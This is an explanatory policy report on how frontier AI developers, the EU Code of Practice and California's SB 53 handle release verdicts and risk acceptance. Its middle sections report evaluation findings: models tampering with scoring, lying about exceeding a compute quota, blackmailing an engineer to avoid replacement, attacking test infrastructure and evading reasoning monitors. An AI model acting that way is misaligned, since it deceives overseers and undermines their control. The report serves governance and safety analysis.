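# Legally required risk-acceptance statements for frontier AI releases in the EU and California

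## What a release verdict is and what it means to accept a risk

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish an account of each new model's dangers when they release it. The account includes a conclusion that the remaining risk is low enough to release the model. That conclusion and the company's reasons for it make up the release verdict. Companies first gave these verdicts under rules they wrote themselves. Since 2025, the European Union and California have also had rules that affect these verdicts, but they differ on whether a developer must find the risk acceptable or only publish what it knows.

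Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators have used computation as a stand-in. The EU's AI Act classes a model as having "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. In July 2025, CSET (2025), a policy research center at Georgetown University, put GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet above that threshold. Developers have long since released more capable models than these four.

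Developers call the published account a system card. It describes their tests of the model and the safeguards around it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages. It covers weapons, hacking, harmful requests, the model's conduct when it works on its own as an agent, and the model's welfare. The verdict may be a single line. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, the verdict on one class of danger is that "the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low". Misalignment means a model's tendency to act against human intent or values.

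That line is a rating, but it doesn't include which rating would have kept Opus 5.5 from release. Anthropic refers readers to a separate risk report from August for the reasoning. The standard belongs in a framework, which is a developer's standing written rules for assessing and reducing severe risks. Anthropic has two, an older Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework that it wrote to meet the European and Californian rules. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's September 1 announcement, tied the verdict on the model GPT-6 Astra directly to that framework. The company believed that "Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". This is closer to a complete verdict because it refers to a standard and to the decision that follows from meeting it.

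### Accepting a risk

Safety engineers dealt with this kind of decision long before AI developers did, and they follow much the same procedure in chemical works as in aircraft factories. They identify what could go wrong, estimate how likely it is and how severe it would be, and compare the estimate with a criterion set beforehand. If the risk meets the criterion, they accept it. If not, they either reduce the risk and estimate again, or stop.

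Suppose a plant may operate only if the yearly chance of a fatal gas leak is below one in a million. The engineers estimate one in 200,000, which is five times too high. They add a second valve that would fail to close one time in ten. If the two valves fail independently, the estimate drops to one in two million and the plant passes. But if the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, a careful rule would require it to be below one in ten million, and the plant would fail again. The extra factor is a safety margin. Accepting a risk in this sense means knowingly deciding to live with the risk that remains, which is different from declaring the plant safe.

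The calculation needs to account for severity separately from the expected death toll. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing ten people and a one-in-a-million chance of killing ten thousand both have an expected toll of 0.01 deaths. Many people who would accept the first risk would refuse the second, and frontier AI rules mostly cover harms of the larger kind.

Aviation is a strict example. European and American authorities expect any failure that would destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which their guidance defines as a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. The authority sets that figure and examines the manufacturer's case for having met it.

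Risk assessment for frontier AI follows the same steps, but with less exact standards and estimates. Under the EU's Code of Practice, as CSET describes it, a developer identifies risks, estimates their likelihood and severity, compares the estimates with criteria it defined in advance, and repeats the process until every risk is acceptable. The developer sets the acceptable level itself. CSET argues that a company that has written down its criteria cannot quietly loosen them in the week before a launch. The estimates may be quantitative, qualitative or something in between, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Nobody has decades of accident records for catastrophes caused by AI models, so requiring airline-style figures would probably lead developers to invent them.

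The drawback is that outsiders struggle to tell how close a model came to failing. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's November system card, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) described the company's ratings as "a function of vibes". In his account, the scores go up a little, and then Anthropic decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. He thought most of the decisions were good, but he wanted to know what score on the biological tests would have changed Anthropic's decision.

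A numerical criterion can still leave room for dispute. One of Anthropic's tests for dangerous automation of research is whether AI has produced a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's own progress. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 had not, and it reached the same conclusion about the model's successor, Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz disputed the finding for Mythos 5.2, citing an estimate by the evaluation group METR that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. An estimate of 1.9 is below the limit of 2 if read as exact, but almost any safety margin would put it over. Developers can also tighten or relax the tests they must pass. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for research automation and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report.

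### Reporting, judging and being barred from proceeding

Suppose a test shows that a model tries to evade its monitors in one run out of fifty. A law could require the developer only to publish this figure, however alarming it is. It could instead require the developer to judge the result by stating whether that rate is acceptable under its own criterion and why. This is a heavier burden because others can then challenge the criterion and the reasoning. But the developer could still publish a judgment that the risk is unacceptable and release the model anyway, unless the law also barred it from proceeding in that case.

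The duties are separate in practice. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic reported that it now rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", because recent disclosures about the behavior of models in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. It released the model the same day. The release is consistent with the new rating if Anthropic had always been willing to accept a "low" risk, but readers cannot tell from the rating alone where the company's limit was.

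In the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI set itself a rule not to deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. At the next level, "Critical", safeguards must also be in place during development. A model reaches the Critical threshold for hacking if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems with no human help. OpenAI at first judged only that Astra might reach this level, and over several weeks it delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened and tested its protections. On September 1 it announced that Astra did meet the threshold and that the safeguards were now good enough for release.

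How much protection is "sufficient" is vaguer. An internal group of OpenAI's leaders recommends the safeguards, and OpenAI both set the standard and decided when Astra had met it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on November 17. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes the determination for the models in that card, which lists the thresholds each model meets and adds that OpenAI has applied its "strongest safeguards yet". Safeguards can be stronger than all earlier ones and still be too weak for the model, so a verdict amounts to accepting a risk only if it compares the safeguards with a standard.

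A prohibition on proceeding is therefore only as strict as the criterion it depends on. A developer that writes a lenient criterion can comply fully and never have to stop.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A verdict on misalignment depends on a model's capabilities and its propensities, which need separate tests. Capabilities are things the model can do, whether or not it ever would, while propensities are things it tends to do, such as making up facts or ignoring an instruction to stop.

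Two OpenAI models from 2026 show how far a model's capability and its behavior can diverge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a test of breaking into 22 pieces of software like those used in the company's internal systems. Astra broke into ten and Sol into one. OpenAI also gave each model the hardest tasks from a hacking evaluation to see whether it would attack the security infrastructure around the test instead of solving the problem. Sol, running without its normal safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of the runs, while Astra did not try in any.

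The model far more capable of harm behaved better. The other kept going after forbidden targets but lacked much of the skill to exploit them, and it fell short of the level OpenAI calls Critical. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe can still do harm. Agents running the same hacking evaluation had earlier compromised a third party's systems, in what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident.

Astra's clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks from the numbers alone. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI expanded its caveats to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings, and that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Astra is also better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI monitors for signs of trouble, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told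 it to. Greater capability can therefore weaken the evidence about a model's propensities.

A model's overall risk can also rise while its behavior improves. In April 2026 Anthropic judged the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". Yalvaçer points out in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that, by the company's own measures, this was also its best-aligned model to date. Its lapses were rarer but could have worse consequences, because the model had become more skilled at software and hacking, and so at working around restrictions, and people were using it with less supervision.

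Redwood Research, an AI safety group, has published an argument that models at the level of Claude Mythos seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe even if the alignment assessment has missed something, so little yet depends on the assessment. That may well be right for a given model, but a verdict based on limited capability stops being valid as models become more capable. A reader therefore needs to know whether a developer means that its model *would not* do great harm or that it *could not*.

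Anthropic believes misalignment could lead to catastrophe when people rely heavily on a model and give it wide access to sensitive assets, and the model has at least a moderate ability to pursue goals on its own and hide what it is doing. It believes Mythos 5.1 fits that description. In its August risk report, Anthropic nonetheless argues that the risk is low, based on four separate claims: the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the misalignment Anthropic knows of would do little expected harm, severe misalignment it has failed to notice is very unlikely, and its safeguards would probably catch much of the rest. These claims concern capability, propensity and protection, and the verdict could be wrong if any of them is false.

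Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Misalignment can lead to it, but operators still have control of a misaligned model if they can switch it off. People could also lose control of systems that have no hostile tendency, by handing over more work than anyone can follow or halt in time. A verdict can address misalignment without addressing loss of control, or the reverse, because misalignment is a property of the model and loss of control is an outcome that depends as much on the people and institutions around it.

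### The two sets of rules

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and enforcement begins on August 2, 2026. On July 10, 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice that developers may sign as a way of complying. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to determine that a model's systemic risks are acceptable before releasing it. Loss of control is among the risks they must always assess.

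California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework, and a report with each new frontier model, but does not require them to conclude that the risk is acceptable.

Developers were already issuing release verdicts voluntarily, so a verdict in a 2026 system card does not show that a law required it. The open questions are whether the law now requires a developer to reach a verdict on loss of control and on misalignment, and whose standard determines whether the risk is low enough.

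## Before the laws: developers set and judged their own release tests

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of this kind, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with the first version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. No law required these documents. The companies each listed a few dangerous capabilities and described the point at which each capability would become a serious threat. They promised to test new models for these capabilities and to add safeguards to any model that reached that point.

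In OpenAI's first version, the company rated each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in four categories: persuasion, cybersecurity, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It then rated the model again with safeguards in place, and could deploy it only if this second rating was Medium or below. OpenAI repeated this unusually plain rule in its *o3-mini System Card* in January 2025. The model had scored no higher than Medium even without safeguards, so the rule did not prevent its deployment.

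### The promises made at Seoul

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments held an AI summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies agreed to the two governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu. The UK government had added more names by February 2025.

Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in early 2025. In it, the company would set thresholds at which a severe risk, unless adequately reduced, would be "deemed intolerable". It would also explain how it chose the thresholds and give examples of situations that would cross them. It could base them on model capabilities, estimated risk, existing safeguards or something else, as long as it was possible to check whether a model had breached them. The companies also promised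 to monitor how close their models came to the thresholds. They committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep a risk below its threshold.

On paper this is a strict bar on proceeding, since it covers development as well as release, but the commitments were voluntary. The text names no regulator or penalty, and it lets a company change its approach later if it explains the change publicly. Companies were to consult their home governments about thresholds only "as appropriate". Each company could also decide which severe risks to cover. The text doesn't mention loss of control or misalignment, so a company could have kept every promise with thresholds only for weapons and hacking.

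The frameworks that followed were looser than the Seoul commitments in places. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), published on February 4, said the plan for a model whose risks exceeded the available safeguards "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". At Seoul, Google had promised to stop in that situation, but the framework treated stopping as one option. OpenAI reserved the right to lower its own safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that it rigorously confirmed the facts, judged that the change did not meaningfully increase overall risk, announced the change, and stayed more protective than the competitor. Nobody was responsible for deciding whether either clause was compatible with the Seoul commitments.

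### Three verdicts from the spring of 2025

OpenAI released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini on April 16, 2025, one day after it published the second version of its framework. In the system card, OpenAI (2025) reported that its internal Safety Advisory Group had found that the models "do not reach the High threshold in any of our three Tracked Categories". These were biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). The new framework had dropped persuasion and moved most of autonomy to a list of topics for further research, because OpenAI thought its accounts of how such harm would occur were not yet mature enough.

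OpenAI defined the thresholds in words. A model would count as High in biology if it could meaningfully help someone with only basic technical training create a known biological threat. It would count as High in self-improvement if its effect were equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI ran tests as proxies for these thresholds, and the advisory group then judged the evidence as a whole. OpenAI wrote that several biology tests showed its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. The models were further from the threshold in cybersecurity, where neither model could complete either of two simulated network attacks until testers gave it part of the solution code.

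A model below High did not need a Safeguards Report, the document in which OpenAI would assess the risk remaining after its protections were in place. OpenAI says it added significant protections anyway. In its verdict on o3, OpenAI did not accept any stated amount of remaining risk, because it had found the models too weak to require that assessment.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which its policy required for any model that could substantially help someone develop CBRN weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could not rule it out either, so it applied the protections as a "precautionary, provisional action". It had ruled out the need for ASL-4. Its policy required tests covering CBRN weapons, cybersecurity and autonomous capabilities. One internal team wrote up the results, a second team criticized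 the write-up, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision.

The difference matters in borderline cases. Given similar evidence that a model's ability in biology is near the threshold, a developer that asks whether the model has reached it will release the model without the extra safeguards, while one that asks whether it can rule that out will add them. Companies writing their own rules could choose either approach.

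Google DeepMind used Critical Capability Levels, the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable route. The levels covered CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, machine-learning research and "deceptive alignment", the company's term for AI systems purposefully undermining human control. In its June 2025 technical report, *Gemini 2.5*, the company found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached none of these levels and was "unlikely to pose significant risk of severe harm".

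Google DeepMind's framework had something close to a safety margin, because it set alert thresholds far enough below the critical levels that a model under the alert should not reach the critical level before the next round of tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro set off one alert, for help with high-impact cyberattacks. Google responded with more frequent testing and faster work on safeguards, and released the model. Google had no dedicated test for another critical level, which covered AI that substantially accelerates AI progress (to twice its earlier rate, for example). It inferred from the model's scores on research engineering tasks that the answer to whether the model had reached this level was "likely no", but its summary table listed the level as not reached, without the qualifier.

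### Whether misaligned behavior could have stopped a release

Outside testers had found bad behavior in o3. METR spent 15 days evaluating early versions of the two OpenAI models and found that o3 cheated in about 1 percent of its task attempts. One task was to make a calculation run faster on a graphics chip. In 5 of 24 experiments, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring instead, for example by altering the timer to make its program appear implausibly fast. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave a model 100 computing credits for a job that needed more and told it not to change the quota. The model raised the quota to 500 and, when an administrator asked about it, said it had stayed within the original limit.

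Neither group thought these tendencies made a catastrophe likely. OpenAI published the findings in the card, but not in the chapter that supports the verdict, and under the framework they had almost no bearing on it. OpenAI required a report on safeguards against misalignment only once a model had reached High in one of the three tracked categories. Below that level, a model could repeatedly lie to its operators in tests without affecting its classification.

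Evidence that a model was hiding its abilities during tests, which researchers call sandbagging, could have indirectly pushed it over the High line. Under its framework, OpenAI was to find a way around the problem or assume a cautiously high score. METR saw no sign of deliberate sandbagging in o3's outputs, though it warned that such outputs would not necessarily reveal it.

Anthropic went further in testing for misalignment, publishing its first broad alignment assessment with Opus 4. The assessment looked for problems including hidden goals, sabotage and deception. In one scenario, the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails revealing that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. It tried to blackmail the engineer in 84 percent of runs, even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and as sharing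 its values. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that blackmail was the model's only way to improve its odds of avoiding replacement.

Apollo Research tested an early version of Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying it, even inside Anthropic. Anthropic traced most of this behavior to the early version's readiness to follow harmful instructions. It retrained the model, partly by restoring a dataset it had accidentally left out, and considered the problem largely fixed.

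Anthropic then gave a separate conclusion on alignment: "we don't believe that these concerns constitute a major new risk". It reasoned that Opus 4 had no coherent misaligned tendencies, generally preferred to behave safely, and was poor at pursuing a misaligned aim on its own. But Anthropic did not measure this conclusion against any threshold. The Responsible Scaling Policy then in force called for a formal case about misaligned goals only when a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic wrote that all the testing in the card had informed its decision to deploy, and the retraining suggests that it took the results seriously. Bad results could have persuaded the company to hold Opus 4 back, but its policy did not specify any alignment result that would have required it to do so.

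Of the three, only Google DeepMind had release thresholds for this danger, but it defined them by a model's abilities. A model would reach the first level if it understood its own situation and could evade basic oversight well enough that Google could no longer rule out the model significantly undermining human control. To measure this, testers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a devious goal and watched whether it could achieve it unnoticed. The model solved 2 of 5 stealth challenges and 2 of 11 situational awareness challenges. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared developers' testing in *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) and noted that Google's work on deceptive alignment covered capabilities "but not propensities".

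Google wanted to be able to argue that a model was safe to deploy even if it were trying to undermine control. An advantage of this approach is that the argument doesn't depend on the model behaving honestly in tests. It also means that proof of a hostile tendency would not have changed the verdict on a model that lacked the skill to act on it. An outside group examined a May preview of Gemini for its inclination to deceive and judged the model incapable of catastrophic harm when it schemed. The framework listed no safeguard for models capable enough to evade automated monitoring of their reasoning, though it said research was in progress.

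### Late and missing reports

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, Google's name for a system card. Fortune (2025) reported on April 9 that critics saw this as a breach of promises Google had made at the White House in July 2023 and again at Seoul. Google replied that a report was coming. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) followed on April 16, with a note that a further report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". An AI governance expert told Fortune that the card was meager and worrisome. The technical report with the verdict quoted above came out in June. According to Google Cloud, the model became generally available that same month. By then people had been using earlier versions for more than two months.

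Whether Google broke that promise is arguable, because it had labeled the March version experimental and the Seoul text sets no deadline for reporting on a model. The label made no difference to anyone who wanted to know whether the model was safe before using it.

Other gaps arose because companies decided for themselves which models needed an assessment. Fortune reported that OpenAI issued no safety report for GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, saying it was "not a frontier model". Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's and drew similar criticism. Anthropic's policy required new testing only if a model was "notably more capable" than its predecessor, which meant a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better methods) or six months of accumulated improvements. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1 System Card*, that model needed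 no new evaluations under this policy in August 2025, but the company voluntarily ran some automated ones.

Companies could also change a commitment before they had to meet it. In *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a freelance journalist pointed out that Anthropic had once committed to defining ASL-4 before releasing a model that needed ASL-3, but had removed that commitment from its policy by the time it released Opus 4. Anthropic answered that it had disclosed the change in a marked-up copy linked from its page of past versions. That is a fair defense against the charge of secrecy, but the company could still release itself from the commitment.

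Developers have since replaced several of these rules. OpenAI issued a second version of its 2023 framework in April 2025, and Anthropic has replaced the policy it applied to Opus 4. Google DeepMind moved from version 2.0 to version 3 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. It released its next major model that November, and the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes the company's handling of misalignment risk as "exploratory".

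In section 1(l) of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), passed a year after Governor Newsom vetoed the more demanding SB 1047, the California Legislature acknowledged that the major developers had made frameworks an industry best practice. But it found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" for transparency and public protection. The spring 2025 releases support this finding. Readers could not have used the three companies' verdicts to rank o3, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by biological danger, because each company had drawn its line in a different place and in its own words. The finding concerns reporting and does not fault the developers for setting their thresholds too leniently or for deciding for themselves whether their models had crossed them.

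## The EU Code of July 2025: a finding that the risk is acceptable

European law makes developers answerable for the risk itself as well as for reporting it, but the binding part of that law is short. *Article 55* of the AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk, usually the company that developed it, to evaluate the model, including by attacking it to look for weaknesses. The provider must also "assess and mitigate" systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The article doesn't contain the word "acceptable", set a level to which providers must reduce a risk, or require them to reach any conclusion before release.

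The duty to determine whether a model's risks are acceptable comes from the Code of Practice, which is voluntary. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten commitments for providers of these models. Under the fourth, a signatory promises to make that determination for systemic risks and to go ahead only if they are acceptable. The Code also states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A signatory could therefore follow every step and still breach Article 55, while a company that never signed could, at least in principle, comply with Article 55 without determining whether its model's risks are acceptable.

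Article 55 gives a presumption of conformity only to companies that meet European harmonised standards, the formal technical standards that the Code stands in for until they are ready. Regulators will assume that these companies comply with the law. Companies that sign the Code get a more modest benefit under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission will concentrate on checking whether they keep to the Code, and it may count their commitments in their favor when it sets a fine. Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on the Code during its drafting, therefore overstated the benefit when he wrote in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) that companies following the Code gain a "presumption of conformity".

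### Who is covered and who has signed

Exceeding the threshold of 10^25 operations creates only a presumption that a model has systemic risk. A provider has to estimate the computation before the main training run begins, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the threshold. With the notification, it can argue that the model will still be less capable than the most advanced models. The provider carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. It can't rely on its safeguards for this argument, because the Commission's view is that a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks that need continued assessment.

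The "most advanced models" used for comparison change as the field advances. The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would face these duties. In a statement published with *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, the chairs and vice-chairs warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise it or find a better measure. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to give organizations more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk AI systems. The law firm Steptoe noted that the amendments did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models.

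The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 companies as full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are small, and the safety chapter matters only to the few with models above the Act's systemic-risk threshold. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, three of the leading Chinese developers, are not on the list. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported. xAI has therefore made the same commitments as OpenAI and Google on deciding whether a model's risk is acceptable for release, but it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

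Meta declined to sign. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) also reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to join. Signing is formally optional and has no deadline, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, but a company that does not sign must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" with Article 55. The Commission expects it to report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they are enough, for instance through a gap analysis against the Code's measures. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models.

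The Code is therefore still the benchmark for Meta. If Meta assessed and reduced the risks of a new model but never stated that the remaining risk was acceptable, a gap analysis would show that this determination was missing. Meta would then have to persuade the Commission that Article 55 doesn't require one, and it would have a reasonable argument based on the article's wording. The Commission's guidelines don't settle the point, and they aren't binding in any case, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

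### From a list of risks to a decision

A signatory must first complete its framework, at least two weeks before it releases a model. The framework must contain the acceptance criteria, the reasons for them, and an outline of the safeguards needed at each risk tier. It must also include a forecast of when the company will build a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days of the framework's approval. The company may revise the framework, but must log how it changed and why. A signatory could still drop a commitment, as Anthropic did with its promise on ASL-4, but it would have to give the AI Office its reasons.

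For each model, the company then identifies the risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behavior; and loss of control. The company must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Companies had more freedom to choose which risks to cover under the Seoul commitments. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework three months before the Code appeared. Papadatos noted that in July 2025 no company's framework fully covered all four compulsory risks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not address manipulation, and Meta's framework left out loss of control.

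The company then analyses each risk by describing scenarios in which it could lead to harm and by testing the model. It must use independent outside evaluators as well as its own staff, unless the model qualifies for an exemption or the company makes a genuine search and finds nobody suitable. If it finds nobody, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The drafters suggest that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. METR had 15 days to test early versions of o3 and o4-mini.

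Measure 3.4 of the Code requires companies to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm. Papadatos considered this a major advance, because companies had usually compared test scores with capability thresholds and never estimated the risk. But the estimate can be entirely qualitative. The drafters' examples include a single word, such as "moderate" or "critical", and a pair of entries, such as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact. A company may instead give a percentage range and a range of damage in euros. Anthropic's rating of "low rather than very low" would be in an allowed format if the company had considered both probability and severity in choosing it.

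Under Measure 4.1, the company uses the risk estimate to decide whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable tiers of model capability. It may add other elements, such as the model's propensities or an estimate of risk. At least one tier must lie beyond the model's present level. Otherwise, the model could already be past the highest tier, and the tiers would not register any capabilities it gained later. For other risks, the company can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

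Reaching a tier doesn't automatically make the risk unacceptable. The company explains in its framework how it will use the tiers to judge each risk and the model's overall systemic risk, and its judgment will usually depend on safeguards. It has to decide on this method in advance, but it need not name any capability so dangerous that it would withhold the model however good the safeguards were. Papadatos described a slightly stronger requirement, writing that companies would have to decide in advance which levels of capability were unacceptable.

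The company must apply the criteria with a safety margin that allows for growth in the model's capabilities after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out everything the model can do, and safeguards that people or the model itself may get around. Suppose a developer's next tier for biological weapons starts at 60 percent on some test, and a new model scores 50. In the past, users have got up to 8 points more out of the developer's models than its testers did, and the developer expects updates after release to add another 5. The model could therefore reach 63, so the developer should treat it as being in the higher tier. The Code gives no such figures. It requires a margin "appropriate for the systemic risk", so a developer could set a margin of 3 points instead, but would have to defend it as appropriate.

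If the company finds the risks acceptable, it may go ahead. Otherwise, Measure 4.2 bars it from proceeding until it has made changes and repeated the identification, analysis and determination. Depending on the case, it must withhold the model, restrict access to it, or withdraw or recall a model already on the market. The same applies if the company can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable. This is stricter than the Google framework of February 2025, under which a pause was one possible response. The measure also has no exception for a competitor's release like the one OpenAI had reserved for itself. A developer that wanted such an exception would have to include it in its acceptance criteria and justify it there.

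The bar also covers development and use. The drafters define "use" as use by the signatory or by others, which on a plain reading includes a company's own researchers working with a model before release. Papadatos read the Code more narrowly, concluding that it excludes models a company trains and uses solely for its own research, because the Act regulates models placed on the EU market. He called this a crucial gap for loss of control.

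Papadatos is probably right about a model that the company never intends to sell. His reading is harder to defend for a model the company plans to put on the market, because the Commission treats a model's life as starting with the main training run and expects the company to assess its risks from then on. The AI Office may still learn of the internal decisions late, because a company owes it a Model Report only when it releases the model, and its staff may have been using the model for months by then.

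Commitment 8 requires a clear division of responsibility within the company for managing these risks. A company is presumed to comply if, among other things, a committee of its board oversees risk management and a senior executive who does not also run research or products monitors it. The drafters did not specify who should decide whether the risk is acceptable. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision on Opus 4 together, and the Code would seem to allow this as long as others at the company had the duty and the resources to check the process. Because the wording has proved hard to apply, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in late October, includes a detailed checklist for it.

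### The justification and who gets to read it

The company reports this finding to the AI Office in its Model Report. Under Measure 7.2, it must give a "detailed justification" for finding the systemic risks acceptable, including the safety margins it used. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and explain how it decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

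The one-line verdicts in recent system cards would not satisfy this requirement on their own. In listing the conditions under which the risk would no longer be acceptable, a company ought to answer Mowshowitz's question about which biological test score would have changed its decision. An honest entry might state that the risk would become unacceptable if novices using the model succeeded at some laboratory task more than a given share of the time. But a company could instead write something vague, such as "a material increase in capabilities", because the conditions must be "reasonably foreseeable" but need not include numbers.

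The rest of the report gives the AI Office some ways to check the justification. The company has to supply its risk estimates, all the test results relevant to understanding the risks, and an explanation of how it scored the tests. It must compare the risks with and without safeguards. For each relevant evaluation, it includes at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. It also outlines how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

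A company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for finding the risk acceptable. For example, one of the listed conditions may have occurred, the model may have gained new tools, or a similar model, including a competitor's, may have been involved in a serious incident or near miss. If the company itself is changing the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must update the report at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one is less than a month away, or the model qualifies as similarly safe to an earlier one.

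The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company may take up to 15 more business days to provide the supporting detail. It must still submit an interim report without delay, containing the full justification Measure 7.2 requires and any information about changes in the wider risk landscape.

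Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro seems inconsistent with these rules, which did not yet exist. The label "experimental" would probably not have exempted the model, since under the Act a company places a model on the market when it first supplies it in the EU in the course of commercial activity, even for free. The rules do let a company deliver the report on the day of release, and the AI Office doesn't have to approve or even read it before the public gets the model.

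The public is entitled to much less than the AI Office. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish a summary of their framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The summary of a Model Report must include a high-level description of the assessment results and the safeguards, but the measure doesn't mention the justification for accepting the risk or the conditions under which that justification would fail. A company could therefore comply by giving the AI Office a careful argument and publishing only a one-line verdict alongside those descriptions. So a public system card that gives a verdict with little explanation is weak evidence that the company has broken the Code.

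### Models that count as similarly safe

Companies release many models that are cheaper or faster variants of existing ones, and repeating the whole assessment for each would largely waste testers' time. The Code therefore has lighter rules for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To claim this for a given risk, the company must foresee no materially different way the new model could cause harm. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The company must also know of no other difference between the models that could materially raise the risk.

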